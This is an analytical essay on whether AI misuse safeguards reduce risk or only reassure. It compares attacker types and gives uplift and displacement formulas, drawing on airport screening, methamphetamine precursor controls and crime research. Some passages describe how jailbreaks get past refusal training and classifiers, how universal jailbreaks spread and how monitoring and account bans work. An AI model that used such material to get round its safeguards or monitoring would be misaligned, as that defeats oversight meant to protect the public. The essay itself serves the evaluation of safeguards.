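# Do AI Misuse Safeguards Reduce Risk or Only Reassure? The Evidence Across Attacker Types

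## What a safeguard must do to reduce risk, and for whom

General-purpose AI models such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks for anyone who opens an account. Some of that help would also be useful to someone trying to make a weapon or break into a computer network. A misuse safeguard is a measure a developer adds to keep people from using a model to cause harm. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) notes that nearly all of leading developers' published safety policies single out hacking as well as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

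Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas that include hacking, fraud and biological misuse. According to the broadcaster WDBO, the people behind them ranged from spyware vendors and "politically motivated individuals" to state-sponsored groups. A safeguard that stops an angry teenager may not slow a government laboratory at all, and the teenager may never have been able to do much damage. So a safeguard can block a great many requests and leave the risk almost unchanged, which would make it what the security writer Bruce Schneier calls security theater.

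### The layers in use

Developers use refusal training to teach the model itself to decline requests that would help with serious harm, often by reference to a written set of principles. Users can get past a model's safeguards with prompts called jailbreaks. In Anthropic's tests, jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time when refusal training was the only safeguard.

Classifiers close many of those gaps. They are separate AI systems that check the user's request (an input classifier) or the model's answer (an output classifier), and either can block the exchange. Anthropic trained its first set on artificial examples generated from written rules, which allow help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most tightly controlled chemicals. With these classifiers running, the 86% fell to 4.4%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a later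 design for hacking requests. A probe of the model's internal activity screens everything and passes on whatever looks related to hacking. A trained language model then examines that portion, and the system combines the two results to decide whether to block. When it blocks a request, on most interfaces an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

Offline monitoring happens after the model has answered. Software, sometimes with human reviewers, searches stored conversations for signs of misuse that an instant check would miss. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) describes a similar safeguard, the "stateful" defense, which considers a user's past requests together and can block requests that look harmless individually but suspicious in combination.

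Providers ban accounts when they have enough evidence of misuse. In its guidance for GPT-5, OpenAI warned business customers that it would cut off an organisation if its high-risk requests continued past a deadline, usually seven days. Providers ban many accounts, including many by mistake. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic received 398,000 appeals from banned users and overturned 42,000 bans.

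A ban does little if the user can open a new account in five minutes. The remedy is to check users' identities, as banks do under know-your-customer rules. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) observe in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* that a user who must prove who they are will struggle to get a second account and will probably attract suspicion by trying.

Restricted access goes further by reserving the riskiest abilities for users the developer has vetted. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model. Anthropic offers Fable to everyone, with blocks on risky biology and hacking, and relaxes some of those blocks in Mythos for approved individuals and organisations. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes a more fine-grained version, in which a user's verified credentials, such as a post at a research institute, would unlock particular categories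 of answer, such as advanced virology. The case for vetting is that much dangerous knowledge also has honest uses. A security tester hired to break into a company's network and a criminal doing the same may type identical requests. The two differ in who is doing the work and under what authorisation, as Anthropic writes of its hacking classifiers, and a classifier cannot determine that from the text.

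The UK government's AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sorts safeguards by function. System safeguards act on people who already have access, access safeguards keep people out, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two working as attackers learn. Maintenance includes paying people who report jailbreaks and retraining the model after a report.

Nearly all of this depends on the developer running the model on its own computers. Anyone can download the files of an open-weight model, so its developer cannot monitor, patch or withdraw it. The downloaded model keeps its refusal training, but a user with the right skills can train it away.

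### Five types of attacker

The AI Security Institute advises developers to state which attackers a safeguard should stop. Zhang collected the descriptions of attackers in twelve developers' safety policies, and they vary in detail. The coding company Magic described a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Others wrote only "low-skilled" or "well-resourced", and Cohere, Naver and Nvidia described no attacker.

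Zhang's scheme grades attackers on six attributes: skill with AI models, knowledge of the subject, organisation, equipment, money and time. It leaves out motive, which determines whether anyone tries and how long they persist, and access to alternatives, which determines how much a given model adds. With those two included, attackers fall roughly into five types.

| Type | Subject expertise | Skill with AI models | Time | Money | Motive | Alternatives |
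|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual user | Little or none | Everyday chatbot use | Minutes to hours | A subscription at most | Curiosity, mischief, a passing grudge | Search engines, free chatbots |
| Determined novice | Basic technical education at most | Basic, improves with practice | Weeks to months | Up to about $30,000 | A settled wish to do serious harm | The internet, books, other models |
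| Organised group | Mixed, with gaps | Mixed; can recruit or buy it | Days to years | Thousands of dollars to many millions | Profit or ideology | Paid help, criminal tools, open-weight models |
| Skilled specialist | High in one field | Often no better than a casual user's | Months | Usually modest | Grievance, ideology or money | Own training, colleagues, a workplace laboratory |
| State-backed team | High in several fields | High, with dedicated staff | Years | Over $10 million | Espionage, sabotage, war | In-house experts and models |

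The boundaries between attacker types are not sharp. A determined novice differs from a casual user more in persistence than in knowledge. Clymer and colleagues count something as a misuse attempt only once a novice has spent more than two weeks on it, and they also set the $30,000 ceiling. Organised groups vary most. In a study Zhang cites of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all the plots cost less than $50,000, but the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million in today's money on its sarin programme.

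The attacker types also can't be ranked from weakest to strongest, because a brilliant specialist can be broke and work alone. The think tank RAND ranks hacking operations in five tiers, from amateurs to the top-priority work of the most capable states, but in that scheme skill, money and time mostly rise together.

Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons concern different attackers. A model crosses the lower threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a known type of weapon. It crosses the higher one if it can replace the rare experts a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having crossed only the lower threshold. A safeguard that is adequate against novices could still be of little use against well-resourced teams.

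### Knowing the subject and knowing the model

Growing a virus and getting a chatbot to discuss it take different skills. Anthropic makes a similar distinction for hacking in a draft scale that grades the severity of jailbreaks. One axis measures how much the output adds to what an attacker could do with existing tools, and whether it would speed up an expert or only help a beginner. Another measures how much skill with language models a person needs to turn the jailbreak into a working attack. A jailbreak can score high on one of these axes and low on the other.

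Zhang's two sample attackers could both be called "moderately capable", but that label would be useless for designing a safeguard against either. One is a radicalised graduate researcher in microbiology who has a university laboratory and several months, but little experience of AI beyond consumer chatbots. The other is a criminal gang of five that is reasonably well funded and comfortable with AI tools, but knows little about its targets.

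A barrier that stops only people who lack jailbreaking skill may therefore hold back the microbiologist, which is valuable, while letting in hobbyists who break models for fun and could do nothing with the result. It may also stop holding back the microbiologist overnight, because jailbreaking skill is easy to pass on. A universal jailbreak can be reused for most harmful requests in a field, whereas a narrow one works on only a few. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds more than 75% of the time in at least one field of misuse. Clymer and colleagues require that it get the same answer to any question as unrestricted access would, with trivial effort from the user. Under either definition, someone with no interest in weapons can find and publish a universal jailbreak, after which the microbiologist needs hardly any skill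 with models.

Expertise also changes how reliable a jailbreak has to be. One that works on one question in ten is nearly useless to a novice who wants help at every step, but it might be enough for a specialist who is stuck at a single point.

### What the model adds

An attacker's baseline is what they could do without the safeguarded model, using the internet, books, other people and other AI models. Uplift is how much the model increases the attacker's chance or speed of success compared with the best of those alternatives. A safeguard can remove only uplift, because an attacker the model refuses can still use those alternatives.

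Uplift can change while the model stays the same. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw that month, when no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would provide no uplift today, because every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

Estimates of how much a safeguard reduces risk therefore depend heavily on the baseline. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, compare attackers who use AI with attackers who use little or none. That suits their purpose, which is to estimate what AI as a whole contributes to risk, but it would overstate the benefit of any single company's safeguards by crediting them with withholding help that a rival's model gives freely. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries*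 handles this better by using test tasks that weaker models cannot solve. Anthropic's system card uses Opus 4.8 as its baseline and concludes that Fable 5.1 gives no uplift on hacking tasks, since Opus 4.8 answers the requests that the classifiers catch. That conclusion holds for this comparison, but it doesn't establish how much Opus 4.8 adds to what attackers could get elsewhere.

### The sum

Murray and colleagues break misuse risk into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. A safeguard's effect fits the same frame. Risk reduction is the fall in expected harm, added up over the types of attacker:

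Risk reduction = Σ (N × u × s × D)

For each attacker type, N is the number of attempts a year, u is how much the model raises an attempt's probability of success, s is the share of attempts in which the safeguard blocks that help, and D is the damage from one success. Σ means the sum over all types. Because the terms are multiplied, a type with no uplift (u = 0) adds nothing to the total, however many of its members the safeguard stops.

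The formula is a simplification. It holds the number of attempts fixed, though more people may try if a tool is easy to use. It also treats each attempt as either stopped or not, while many safeguards only slow the attacker down. A fuller model would estimate how the hours spent evading a safeguard affect expected harm. And nobody can estimate u by intuition. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of cyberattack using estimates from human experts and AI systems. They found no consistent tendency for AI to help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse.

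To illustrate the sum with invented numbers, suppose that each year 10,000 casual users, 100 determined novices and 5 organised groups each make one attempt to misuse a model, and that every success does equal damage. The model doesn't improve a casual user's chance of success, but it raises a novice's by 0.1 percentage points and a group's by 2 points. Safeguards A and B are two ways to protect the model.

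| | Casual users | Novices | Groups | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 10,000 | 100 | 5 | 10,105 |
| Harmful events the model adds | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Share that A stops | 99% | 50% | 0% | 98.5% |
| Events that A prevents | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Share that B stops | 90% | 80% | 60% | 89.9% |
| Events that B prevents | 0 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.14 |

A lets through far fewer attempts than B (155 against 1,022), but it removes only 25% of the added risk, while B removes 70%. The overall block rate is nearly useless here because it mostly measures how well a safeguard handles casual users, who make 99% of the attempts and pose no danger. If A also failed completely against novices, its block rate would fall only from 98.5% to 98.0%, but it would remove none of the added risk.

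Real safeguards may be closer to A's pattern. *Beyond Training* (2026) rates twenty mechanisms for governing AI systems in use, and judges thirteen adequate against low-capability users, six against medium-capability users and three against the most capable. These are judgments about types of mechanism, not measured stopping rates, but they suggest that safeguards become less adequate as users become more capable, which an overall block rate would hide.

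So an overall block rate is not enough to tell whether a safeguard reduces risk or only reassures. We also need to know whom it stops, what those people could do otherwise, and how they respond. In the example, if a free model with no safeguards offered novices the same help, their uplift would disappear and only the groups' 0.1 events would remain. A would then remove none of the risk and B 60% of it. If instead the groups that B turned away all came back with a jailbreak they had bought, B would remove 40% of the original risk, not 70%. The groups might also give up on that model and try a competitor's, as Timm and colleagues warn, or choose a different kind of attack. Switching to another target, method or tool is called displacement, and a developer who counts blocked requests would record it as a success.

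## What security economics and other fields show about visible barriers

Airports, banks and drug agencies put up barriers against determined people long before AI developers did. Economists and criminologists have measured some of the results and explained why a barrier that achieves little can stay popular for years.

### Feeling safe and being safe

Schneier distinguishes two meanings of "security." One is based on probabilities, including how likely an attack is and how much a given measure lowers the odds. The other is how safe people feel, which may not match their actual risk. Schneier (2009), in *Is Aviation Security Mostly for Show?*, defines security theater as measures that make people feel safer without actually making them safer.

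Schneier's examples of security theater include guards who check photo ID in office lobbies, although no one has explained how having ID shows that a visitor is harmless, and the National Guard troops who stood in US airports with unloaded guns after the September 11 attacks. Officials sometimes agree with him. *Everything We Know About Security Is Wrong* (2007), a magazine profile of Schneier, recounts how Kip Hawley, then head of the agency that screens US air passengers, lifted a two-year-old ban on cigarette lighters and called it security theater because terrorists had other ways to set off a bomb.

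Schneier's case against such measures rests mostly on numbers. The United States has 5 million commercial buildings, and terrorists have hundreds of tactics to choose from. A measure designed around the last plot helps only if the next plot resembles it. If a government spends billions protecting railways and terrorists bomb a shopping mall, the government has wasted the money. He would rather pay for intelligence, investigation and emergency response, which work whatever the plan is. British police used ordinary detective work to catch a group that planned to blow up airliners with liquid explosives, and he thinks they would have caught the same people if the target had been a stadium.

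That argument assumes the attackers' second choice is about as good as their first, which isn't always true. Schneier himself grants that airliners are unusually attractive targets because a small bomb can kill everyone aboard. A barrier that pushes a bomber from an airliner to a less deadly target saves lives even if it doesn't prevent an attack.

Schneier has also defended security theater. *In Praise of Security Theater* (Schneier, 2007) describes a maternity ward where every newborn wore an electronic tag that set off an alarm at the doors. Kidnappers had taken about 233 infants in the United States in 22 years, and some 4 million babies were born each year, so a baby's risk was about 1 in 375,000. The risk of dying in infancy was 1 in 145. Schneier concluded that the tags existed mainly to calm mothers whose babies were repeatedly taken away for tests, and that this was a good reason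 to have them. The mothers were more afraid than the facts justified, and a cheap tag brought their fear in line with the actual risk. He makes the same case for tamper-resistant seals on medicines, which a poisoner can defeat but which reassured shoppers after a poisoning scare in the 1980s.

The bracelets may not have been pure theater, though. Shostack + Friends Blog's *No Child Left Untagged* (2005) repeats a claim by the manufacturer, VeriChip, that a tag had stopped an abduction at a hospital in Charlotte, but says the story reads like a press release. Even if the story is true, it hardly settles whether the tags are worth buying. At the rate Schneier gives, a hospital with 4,000 births a year would expect one abduction in about 94 years, so no hospital could learn from its own experience whether the tags work.

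Schneier's two essays also define security theater slightly differently. The 2007 essay defines it by purpose, as security "primarily designed" to make people feel safer, while the 2009 essay defines it by effect, as security that achieves nothing. Only the effect matters for risk, and it can differ from the purpose. A bracelet bought to reassure parents could still catch a kidnapper, and a safeguard that an AI company added sincerely could still be useless.

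The defence holds only when people feel less safe than they are. Glaskowsky (2008), in *Bruce Schneier's New View on Security Theater*, is more sympathetic to theater than Schneier was, and points out that without airport checkpoints many people would have stopped flying. But he also reports an objection from the audience at one of Schneier's talks, that if the threat later grows, people will keep the comfort theater gave them and underestimate the danger. The hospital ran little risk of this because infant abduction was rare and getting rarer. AI models, however, gain abilities with almost every release, so a safeguard that gave the public about the right level of comfort one year could leave it badly overconfident the next.

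Schneier (2008), in *The Difference Between Feeling and Reality in Security*, thinks people notice when a security measure doesn't work if they have enough examples and emotion doesn't interfere too much. People can discover that a burglar alarm is worthless because burglaries are common and anyone can look up the crime rate. If a country suffers no terrorist attacks before it buys a national antiterrorism system and none after, nobody can tell whether the system works. Fraud committed with AI models is closer to burglary in this respect. Safeguards against biological weapons are much harder to judge, since attacks are very rare and the subject is frightening.

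### Why weak measures survive

Even without fear, buyers would struggle to choose well. Ross Anderson, a Cambridge computer scientist who helped found the economics of security, borrows an argument from the economist George Akerlof in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001). Suppose a town has 100 good used cars for sale, worth $3,000 each, and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers who think the odds are even will offer $2,000. No owner of a good car will sell at that price, so only bad cars remain on the market, and once buyers realize this, the price drops to $1,000. Anderson thought security products work the same way. Customers who can't tell strong protection from weak won't pay extra for strong protection, so firms that provide it lose out.

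Customers then fall back on what they can see. Anderson writes that managers often buy products they know to be mediocre from big-name suppliers because nobody gets fired for doing so. Whether independent evaluation helps depends largely on who pays for it. Under an older American scheme, the government tested the products it was going to rely on. Under the European scheme that followed, and the international one after that, vendors paid for the testing, which encouraged them to look for the laboratory that would ask the fewest questions. Anderson had worked on about half a dozen disputed evaluations under the newer rules and found none of them satisfactory. Disputed cases are not a fair sample, but the incentive is clear, and it would apply to any AI company that picks and pays its own outside testers.

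Anderson's other theme is that the people who could prevent a failure are often not the people who suffer from it. When a US customer disputed a cash-machine withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the burden of proof fell on the customer, who could almost never meet it, so the banks grew careless and fraud became widespread. American banks had much less fraud and spent less on security. This problem is severe for AI safeguards, because the victims of an attack planned with a chatbot would mostly have no connection to the company or its customers. The customers, meanwhile, notice how often a safeguard refuses innocent requests.

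Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) disputes the comparison with used cars because a car dealer knows which cars are bad, whereas sellers of security know no more than buyers do. It cites a survey by the research firm Forrester in which nearly every company rated its own controls equally effective, however many incidents it had suffered. Making AI developers disclose how well their safeguards work would help if they know, but otherwise someone has to find out first. They probably know how their safeguards score on their own tests, but not how much harm those safeguards prevent.

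Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research gives a formal argument in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016) that no observation can refute a claim that a security measure is necessary. Anyone can watch a system fail, but no observation can show that it is secure, because an attack might come tomorrow. To refute "without X you are not secure", a critic would have to show that a system without X is secure. Herley had used a password of six lower-case letters at a large online retailer for fifteen years without trouble, but that doesn't refute the advice to use a longer one, because somebody may guess his next year.

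Claims that a measure is sufficient are much easier to disprove, since one successful attack is enough. Measures therefore accumulate, because every new attack is a reason to add one and no possible evidence can justify removing any.

It might seem safer to claim only that a measure improves security. Then we could compare people who use it with people who don't. But if the two groups fare the same, a defender of the measure still has several replies, and any of them might be correct:

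- The measure is a backup. Passengers on ships with and without lifeboats have the same experience until a ship sinks.
- Attackers are using some easier route for now, and will turn to this one when that closes.
- The attack is too rare for the comparison to detect anything.

To see how serious the last problem is, suppose an attack hits one user in a million each year and a measure halves the risk. With 10 million users in each group, we would expect about 10 victims a year without the measure and 5 with it. But even if the measure did nothing, 15 victims would split at least that unevenly between the groups about 30% of the time. Misuse of AI to cause mass casualties is far rarer than one case per million users, so comparing outcomes will not show whether a safeguard prevents it.

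Password rules show how a security measure can stay in place when nobody can make the case for removing it. Herley looked for evidence behind the standard advice that passwords should be long, complicated, different for every account, never written down and regularly changed. He found no organisation that supported its guidance with evidence of better outcomes or a testable claim. Following this advice for 100 accounts would mean memorising the equivalent of the first 1,362 digits of pi. Florêncio, Herley and van Oorschot report that organisations with strict password composition rules appear to fare no better than those without.

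Herley proposes stating in advance the specific conditions under which a security measure should make a visible difference, and dropping the measure if that difference doesn't appear. "Given a sufficiently motivated attacker" is too vague, because one can always reply that the attacker wasn't motivated enough. Similarly, an AI company's claim that "our classifier is necessary to prevent bioterrorism" can't be refuted. The company could instead claim that "skilled testers who know nothing of its design will need more than 40 hours to get past it." Testing could disprove that within a week, though it is a claim about effort, not harm.

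### When few attackers try

A weak barrier can also look strong because few people attack it. Florêncio and Herley (2013) observed that, by the usual standards of the security profession, most internet users ought to be in constant trouble. In one survey, 90% of respondents reused passwords across accounts and 41% shared them with other people. Yet fewer than 5% of users are estimated to lose control of an account in a given year.

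Security engineers usually imagine one attacker facing one defender. That attacker tries everything, so the defender is only as safe as the weakest link. Florêncio and Herley point out that two billion users can't each have a personal attacker. Most online criminals attack people in bulk, and for them a method has to pay on average. In slightly simplified notation, an attacker's expected profit is

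Profit = (1 − b) × Σ (pᵢ × Gᵢ) − C

Here pᵢ is the probability that user i falls for the attack, Gᵢ is what the attacker gains if user i does, b is the chance that a bank or service provider blocks the fraud afterwards, and C is the cost of attacking everyone. The sum is over all the users attacked. If the total is negative, the attack doesn't happen, or doesn't last, even though many individual users would be easy to fool.

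The paper's abstract gives the example of people who use their dog's name as a password. Suppose, with invented numbers, that finding out one user's dog's name costs $1, that the name opens one account in a thousand, and that each opened account yields $200. Attacking a million users would cost $1 million and bring in $200,000. So nobody tries it, and the dog owners go unharmed for years, even though anyone who found out the dog's name could get into their accounts.

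Their safety depends on the attackers' costs, which can change. If an AI model could look up each dog's name for five cents, the same attack would cost $50,000 and make a profit of $150,000, even though the passwords would be no weaker than before. Glaskowsky's audience member had in mind this kind of situation, where people come to believe a defence is working after a long quiet period, and then the threat grows.

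The same equation also shows that an imperfect defence can end a mass attack by making the average attempt unprofitable. A modest obstacle in front of every user may do that.

Florêncio and Herley's model covers attackers who want money and don't care whose it is. It leaves out anyone moved by revenge, curiosity or fame, anyone who is after a particular victim, and the patient, well-funded intruders that the industry calls advanced persistent threats. Modest friction is therefore best suited to attackers like fraud rings. A terrorist group, a state-backed team or a novice with a grudge is closer to the older picture of an attacker who keeps looking for the weakest link. Herley (2016) similarly argues in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that protecting against every possible attack is appropriate where the stakes are very high, but entirely inappropriate for ordinary internet crime. AI developers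 have to deal with both high-stakes attacks and ordinary crime, often through the same safeguard.

### Metal detectors and hijackers

Airport screening is the best-studied visible barrier. US airports began screening all passengers and their hand luggage at the start of 1973, after years of frequent hijackings. Using data up to 1972, the economist William Landes estimated that if nothing had changed, there would have been 41 to 67 more hijackings between 1973 and 1976 than the 11 that took place.

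A forecast of that sort is reliable only if the trend it extends would have continued, and 1972 was the peak of a wave of hijackings for ransom. Some of the hijackers were imitating a man calling himself D. B. Cooper, who parachuted out of an airliner with $200,000 in November 1971. The wave might have subsided somewhat even without screening. But the drop was large and sudden, and later researchers who used different methods also found that screening reduced hijackings.

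Walter Enders and Todd Sandler's *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (1993) examined whether new security policies led terrorists to switch to other kinds of attack. It used quarterly counts of several kinds of international terrorist attack from 1968 to 1988, and a statistical model in which past levels of each kind could influence all the others. After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings and incidents involving diplomats fell, but kidnappings, assassinations and hostage sieges rose. After governments fortified their embassies, sieges declined, but assassinations increased in the long run. In the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, Enders compares terrorist groups to firms and says that when one kind of attack becomes more expensive, they switch to a similar kind that is cheaper.

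CrimeSolutions' *Metal Detectors and Security Screenings at Airports*, a US Justice Department summary, describes a systematic review of five studies of airport security (Lum, Kennedy and Sherley, 2006). On average, tighter security was associated with about 6 fewer hijackings per period and about 6.8 more attacks of other kinds. The reviewers found no statistically significant effect on the two combined. CrimeSolutions still rates the practice "promising" because its rating covers only hijackings.

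Those figures do not prove that airport screening achieved nothing. A result that is not statistically significant is compatible with a real benefit or harm that five studies were too few to detect. Four of the five used data from the same two decades, so they are not really independent. Counting incidents also treats the murder of one official as equal to the seizure of a full airliner, which could hide either a benefit or a harm. According to a US National Science Foundation account of Sandler's research, terrorists who could no longer get into fortified buildings attacked people instead, which may have meant fewer incidents but more casualties.

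In *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005) collected 1,101 hijacking attempts from around the world between 1931 and 2003, with fuller information on the 828 before 1986. They tested whether the time between attempts lengthened after a new policy. Attempts became less frequent once airports had metal detectors and police at the checkpoints, and fewer hijackers headed for Cuba once Cuba made hijacking a crime. But when the researchers separated hijackers by motive, they found that the policies had significantly reduced hijackings by non-terrorists and had no significant effect on hijackings by terrorists.

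This doesn't fit neatly with Enders and Sandler, who found that international terrorists did hijack fewer planes after 1973. The two teams used different data and definitions, which may explain the discrepancy. Both findings suggest a poor outlook for stopping terrorists, who either moved on to kidnapping and murder or kept hijacking planes.

The barrier seems to have worked against the other hijackers, many of whom wanted a free trip to Cuba or ransom money. Kidnapping a diplomat wouldn't get a man to Cuba, so once hijacking became too risky, he had little to switch to. Stopping these hijackers also prevented imitation. In a study of US hijackings from 1968 to 1972 that Dugan and colleagues describe, each successful hijacking led to further attempts, on average 0.75 if it was for transport and two if it was for ransom, while failed hijackings led to none.

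Much later, the US government tested the checkpoints directly. In June 2015 ABC News reported that undercover investigators from the Department of Homeland Security had carried mock weapons and fake explosives through airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts, which means screeners caught about 4% of them. Hijacking had been rare in the United States for decades, apart from the attacks of September 2001, and passengers had presumably assumed that the detection rate was higher.

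The investigators, however, were professionals who knew how screening worked and faced no prison sentence if caught. Their result is good evidence about a skilled attacker who has studied the system, but much weaker evidence about an angry or disturbed passenger who decides that morning to bring a gun and doesn't know he would probably get it through. A checkpoint can deter that passenger while missing nearly everything an expert brings through, at least until the failure rate is widely reported. Similarly, an AI safeguard that experts can beat may deter other people until someone publishes a jailbreak.

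### Cutting off the ingredients of methamphetamine

Drug policy offers a cleaner experiment, because researchers can track a drug's price and purity month by month. In mid-1995 the US government shut down major suppliers of the chemicals that illegal laboratories used to make methamphetamine. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) compared the market before and after.

| | Effect of the 1995 shutdown | Recovery |
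|---|---|---|
| Price | Tripled | Back to its old level within 4 months |
| Purity | Fell from 90% to 20% | Near its old level within 18 months |
| Hospital admissions | Fell by 50% | Near their old level within 18 months |
| Admissions for treatment | Fell by 35% | Near their old level within 18 months |
| Felony methamphetamine arrests | Fell by 50% | Near their old level within 18 months |

Use of the drug among people under arrest fell by 55%, but Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime. Many people would have expected such a fall if addicts were stealing to pay for drugs.

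The operation had a real but temporary benefit. If hospital admissions halved and then climbed back steadily over 18 months, the shutdown prevented about as many admissions as normally occurred in four and a half months. Whether that benefit justified the operation depends on what it cost. The figures from the first few months made the operation look like a triumph, but two years later hardly any effect remained, so a government that kept citing the early figures would have been misleading the public.

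Later controls targeted smaller producers. Several US states restricted sales of cold medicines that people were turning into methamphetamine at home. Because the states acted at different times, researchers could compare those that had restricted sales with those that had not yet done so. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013), in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, estimate that the laws cut the number of laboratories in a state by 36%. Closing home laboratories has some value because they are dangerous in themselves, but having fewer of them does not necessarily mean a smaller drug supply, since a few big producers can replace many small ones.

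Amateurs working on a small scale used to make most of the methamphetamine in the Czech Republic. *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* reports that after the authorities there regulated the ingredients, organised crime and foreign groups became increasingly involved, and the overall number of arrests did not change. The controls seem to have fallen hardest on the people with the fewest resources and left the market to more capable ones. An AI safeguard could have the same effect if it drove off amateurs and led organised groups to invest in getting round it, though driving off the amateurs would still be a gain if some of them were dangerous.

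Supply can stay low for longer where alternatives are scarce. The New Republic's *A Rare Evidence-based Dispatch From The Drug War* compares the American episode with Australia's heroin shortage, and attributes Australia's greater success to its geography, which helped police cut off imports. *Analysis of the UK Government's 10-Year Drugs Strategy* is more sceptical. It counts the Australian shortage among several temporary reductions in supply whose causes are uncertain, since similar efforts elsewhere had no such effect.

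### How much harm moves elsewhere

Terrorists and drug traffickers are unusually persistent. Displacement is much less of a problem for ordinary crime such as burglary and car theft. The criminologists Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures such as better locks, lighting and cameras, and extracted 574 observations of whether crime had moved. They found displacement in 26% of them. In 27%, crime also fell in places or at times that the measure did not cover, which criminologists call diffusion of benefits. Where crime moved to neighbouring areas, the increase there was usually smaller than the original reduction.

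Those percentages depend on what the evaluators counted. If they counted only burglaries in nearby streets, they would have missed a burglar who switched to fraud. Even so, the review is hard to reconcile with the idea that blocking one opportunity just sends criminals to another. Many crimes are opportunistic, and many people who are blocked apparently don't commit another crime instead.

We can combine the two lessons in one formula. Let H be the harm that the blocked attempts would have caused, d the share of blocked attackers who switch to something else, and r the ratio of the substitute's harm to the original's.

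Net harm prevented = H × (1 − d × r)

If half the attackers switch to something half as harmful, the barrier keeps 75% of its benefit. If all of them switch to something equally harmful, it keeps none. If they all switch to something worse, as Sandler suspected of terrorists who moved from attacking buildings to attacking people, the barrier increases total harm. Displacement (d) was very low for the free-trip hijackers. In the methamphetamine market it was low for a few months and high after that, so any estimate of displacement should state the period it covers.

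For AI safeguards, d will usually be lowest among people who act on impulse or don't know where else to go, which describes many casual users and some determined novices. It is likely to be high for organised groups and state-backed teams, which have the time, money and people to look for another way. It is harder to estimate for skilled specialists, who may give up quickly if the model was a convenience or persist for months if it was the only thing they lacked. The quality of the substitute also depends on what other AI models will provide.

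Some measures avoid the problem of attackers switching targets because they act on the attacker. *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (2023) separates defensive measures, which make attacks harder to carry out or less likely to succeed, from proactive ones, which go after the terrorists. Someone in prison can't easily move on to another target. Refusals and classifiers are defensive. An investigation that ends in an arrest is proactive, and monitoring can lead to such an investigation. An account ban by itself leaves the person free to try elsewhere.

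### Telling a working barrier from a reassuring one

The natural experiments suggest what to look for, whether the barrier is a metal detector or an AI classifier.

| Observation | Barrier that reduces harm | Barrier that mostly reassures |
|---|---|---|
| The harm it was meant to stop | Falls further than in similar places without the barrier | Stays level, or falls just as much elsewhere |
| All the harm the same attackers could do | Falls in total | Moves to other targets or methods |
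| Results for each type of attacker | Improve for people able to do serious damage | Improve only for people who posed little threat |
| The same figures two years later | Much of the gain remains | Old levels have returned |
| Covert tests by people as skilled as the attackers | Testers often fail, or need a lot of time and money | Testers get through quickly and cheaply |
| Removing the barrier | Harm rises | Nothing changes |

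A long period without attacks is not in the table because it fits both columns. So does a large number of blocked attempts, as the earlier example of safeguards A and B showed.

Few barriers will have clear results on every row. Airport screening did well on the first row and badly, or at best unclearly, on the second. On the third, its results differed between terrorists and other hijackers, and in 2015 it failed the fifth.

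The worst kinds of AI misuse are too rare for anyone to fill in the first two rows by counting attacks. Evaluation therefore has to rely more on covert tests, on separating attackers by type, and on repeating the tests as attackers learn. Removing a barrier is informative mainly where misuse is common. A company that relaxed a fraud safeguard for a random tenth of its users could see within months whether fraud rose among them, but nobody would propose the same experiment with a safeguard against biological weapons.

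## A model that turns the effort of evasion into expected harm

A developer that can't judge a safeguard by counting attacks can still measure how much work it takes to get past it. In May 2025, Clymer and colleagues proposed a way to convert that measurement into an estimate of expected harm. They built on five principles that the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had published in February for testing safeguards.

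### The five principles

UK AISI's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* is a step-by-step plan, with a template for developers to fill in.

1. State what the safeguards must achieve. A usage policy might forbid customers to carry out cyberattacks with the model. The matching requirement is that the safeguards prevent named types of attacker from doing so.
2. List the safeguards that are supposed to meet the requirement.
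3. Gather evidence that they are sufficient. The developer can pay people to attack the safeguards (red-teaming), run automated attacks, or try a fixed set of harmful requests. Outsiders should either collect some of this evidence or check the developer's.
4. Plan regular retests, because people keep inventing new jailbreaks.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are good enough, write down why, and show the reasoning to outside reviewers.

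The fifth step is the hardest. If testers needed 40 hours to get past a classifier, someone has to decide whether 40 hours is enough. UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes the remaining challenge as deciding what to measure and where to set the threshold for a given level of risk.

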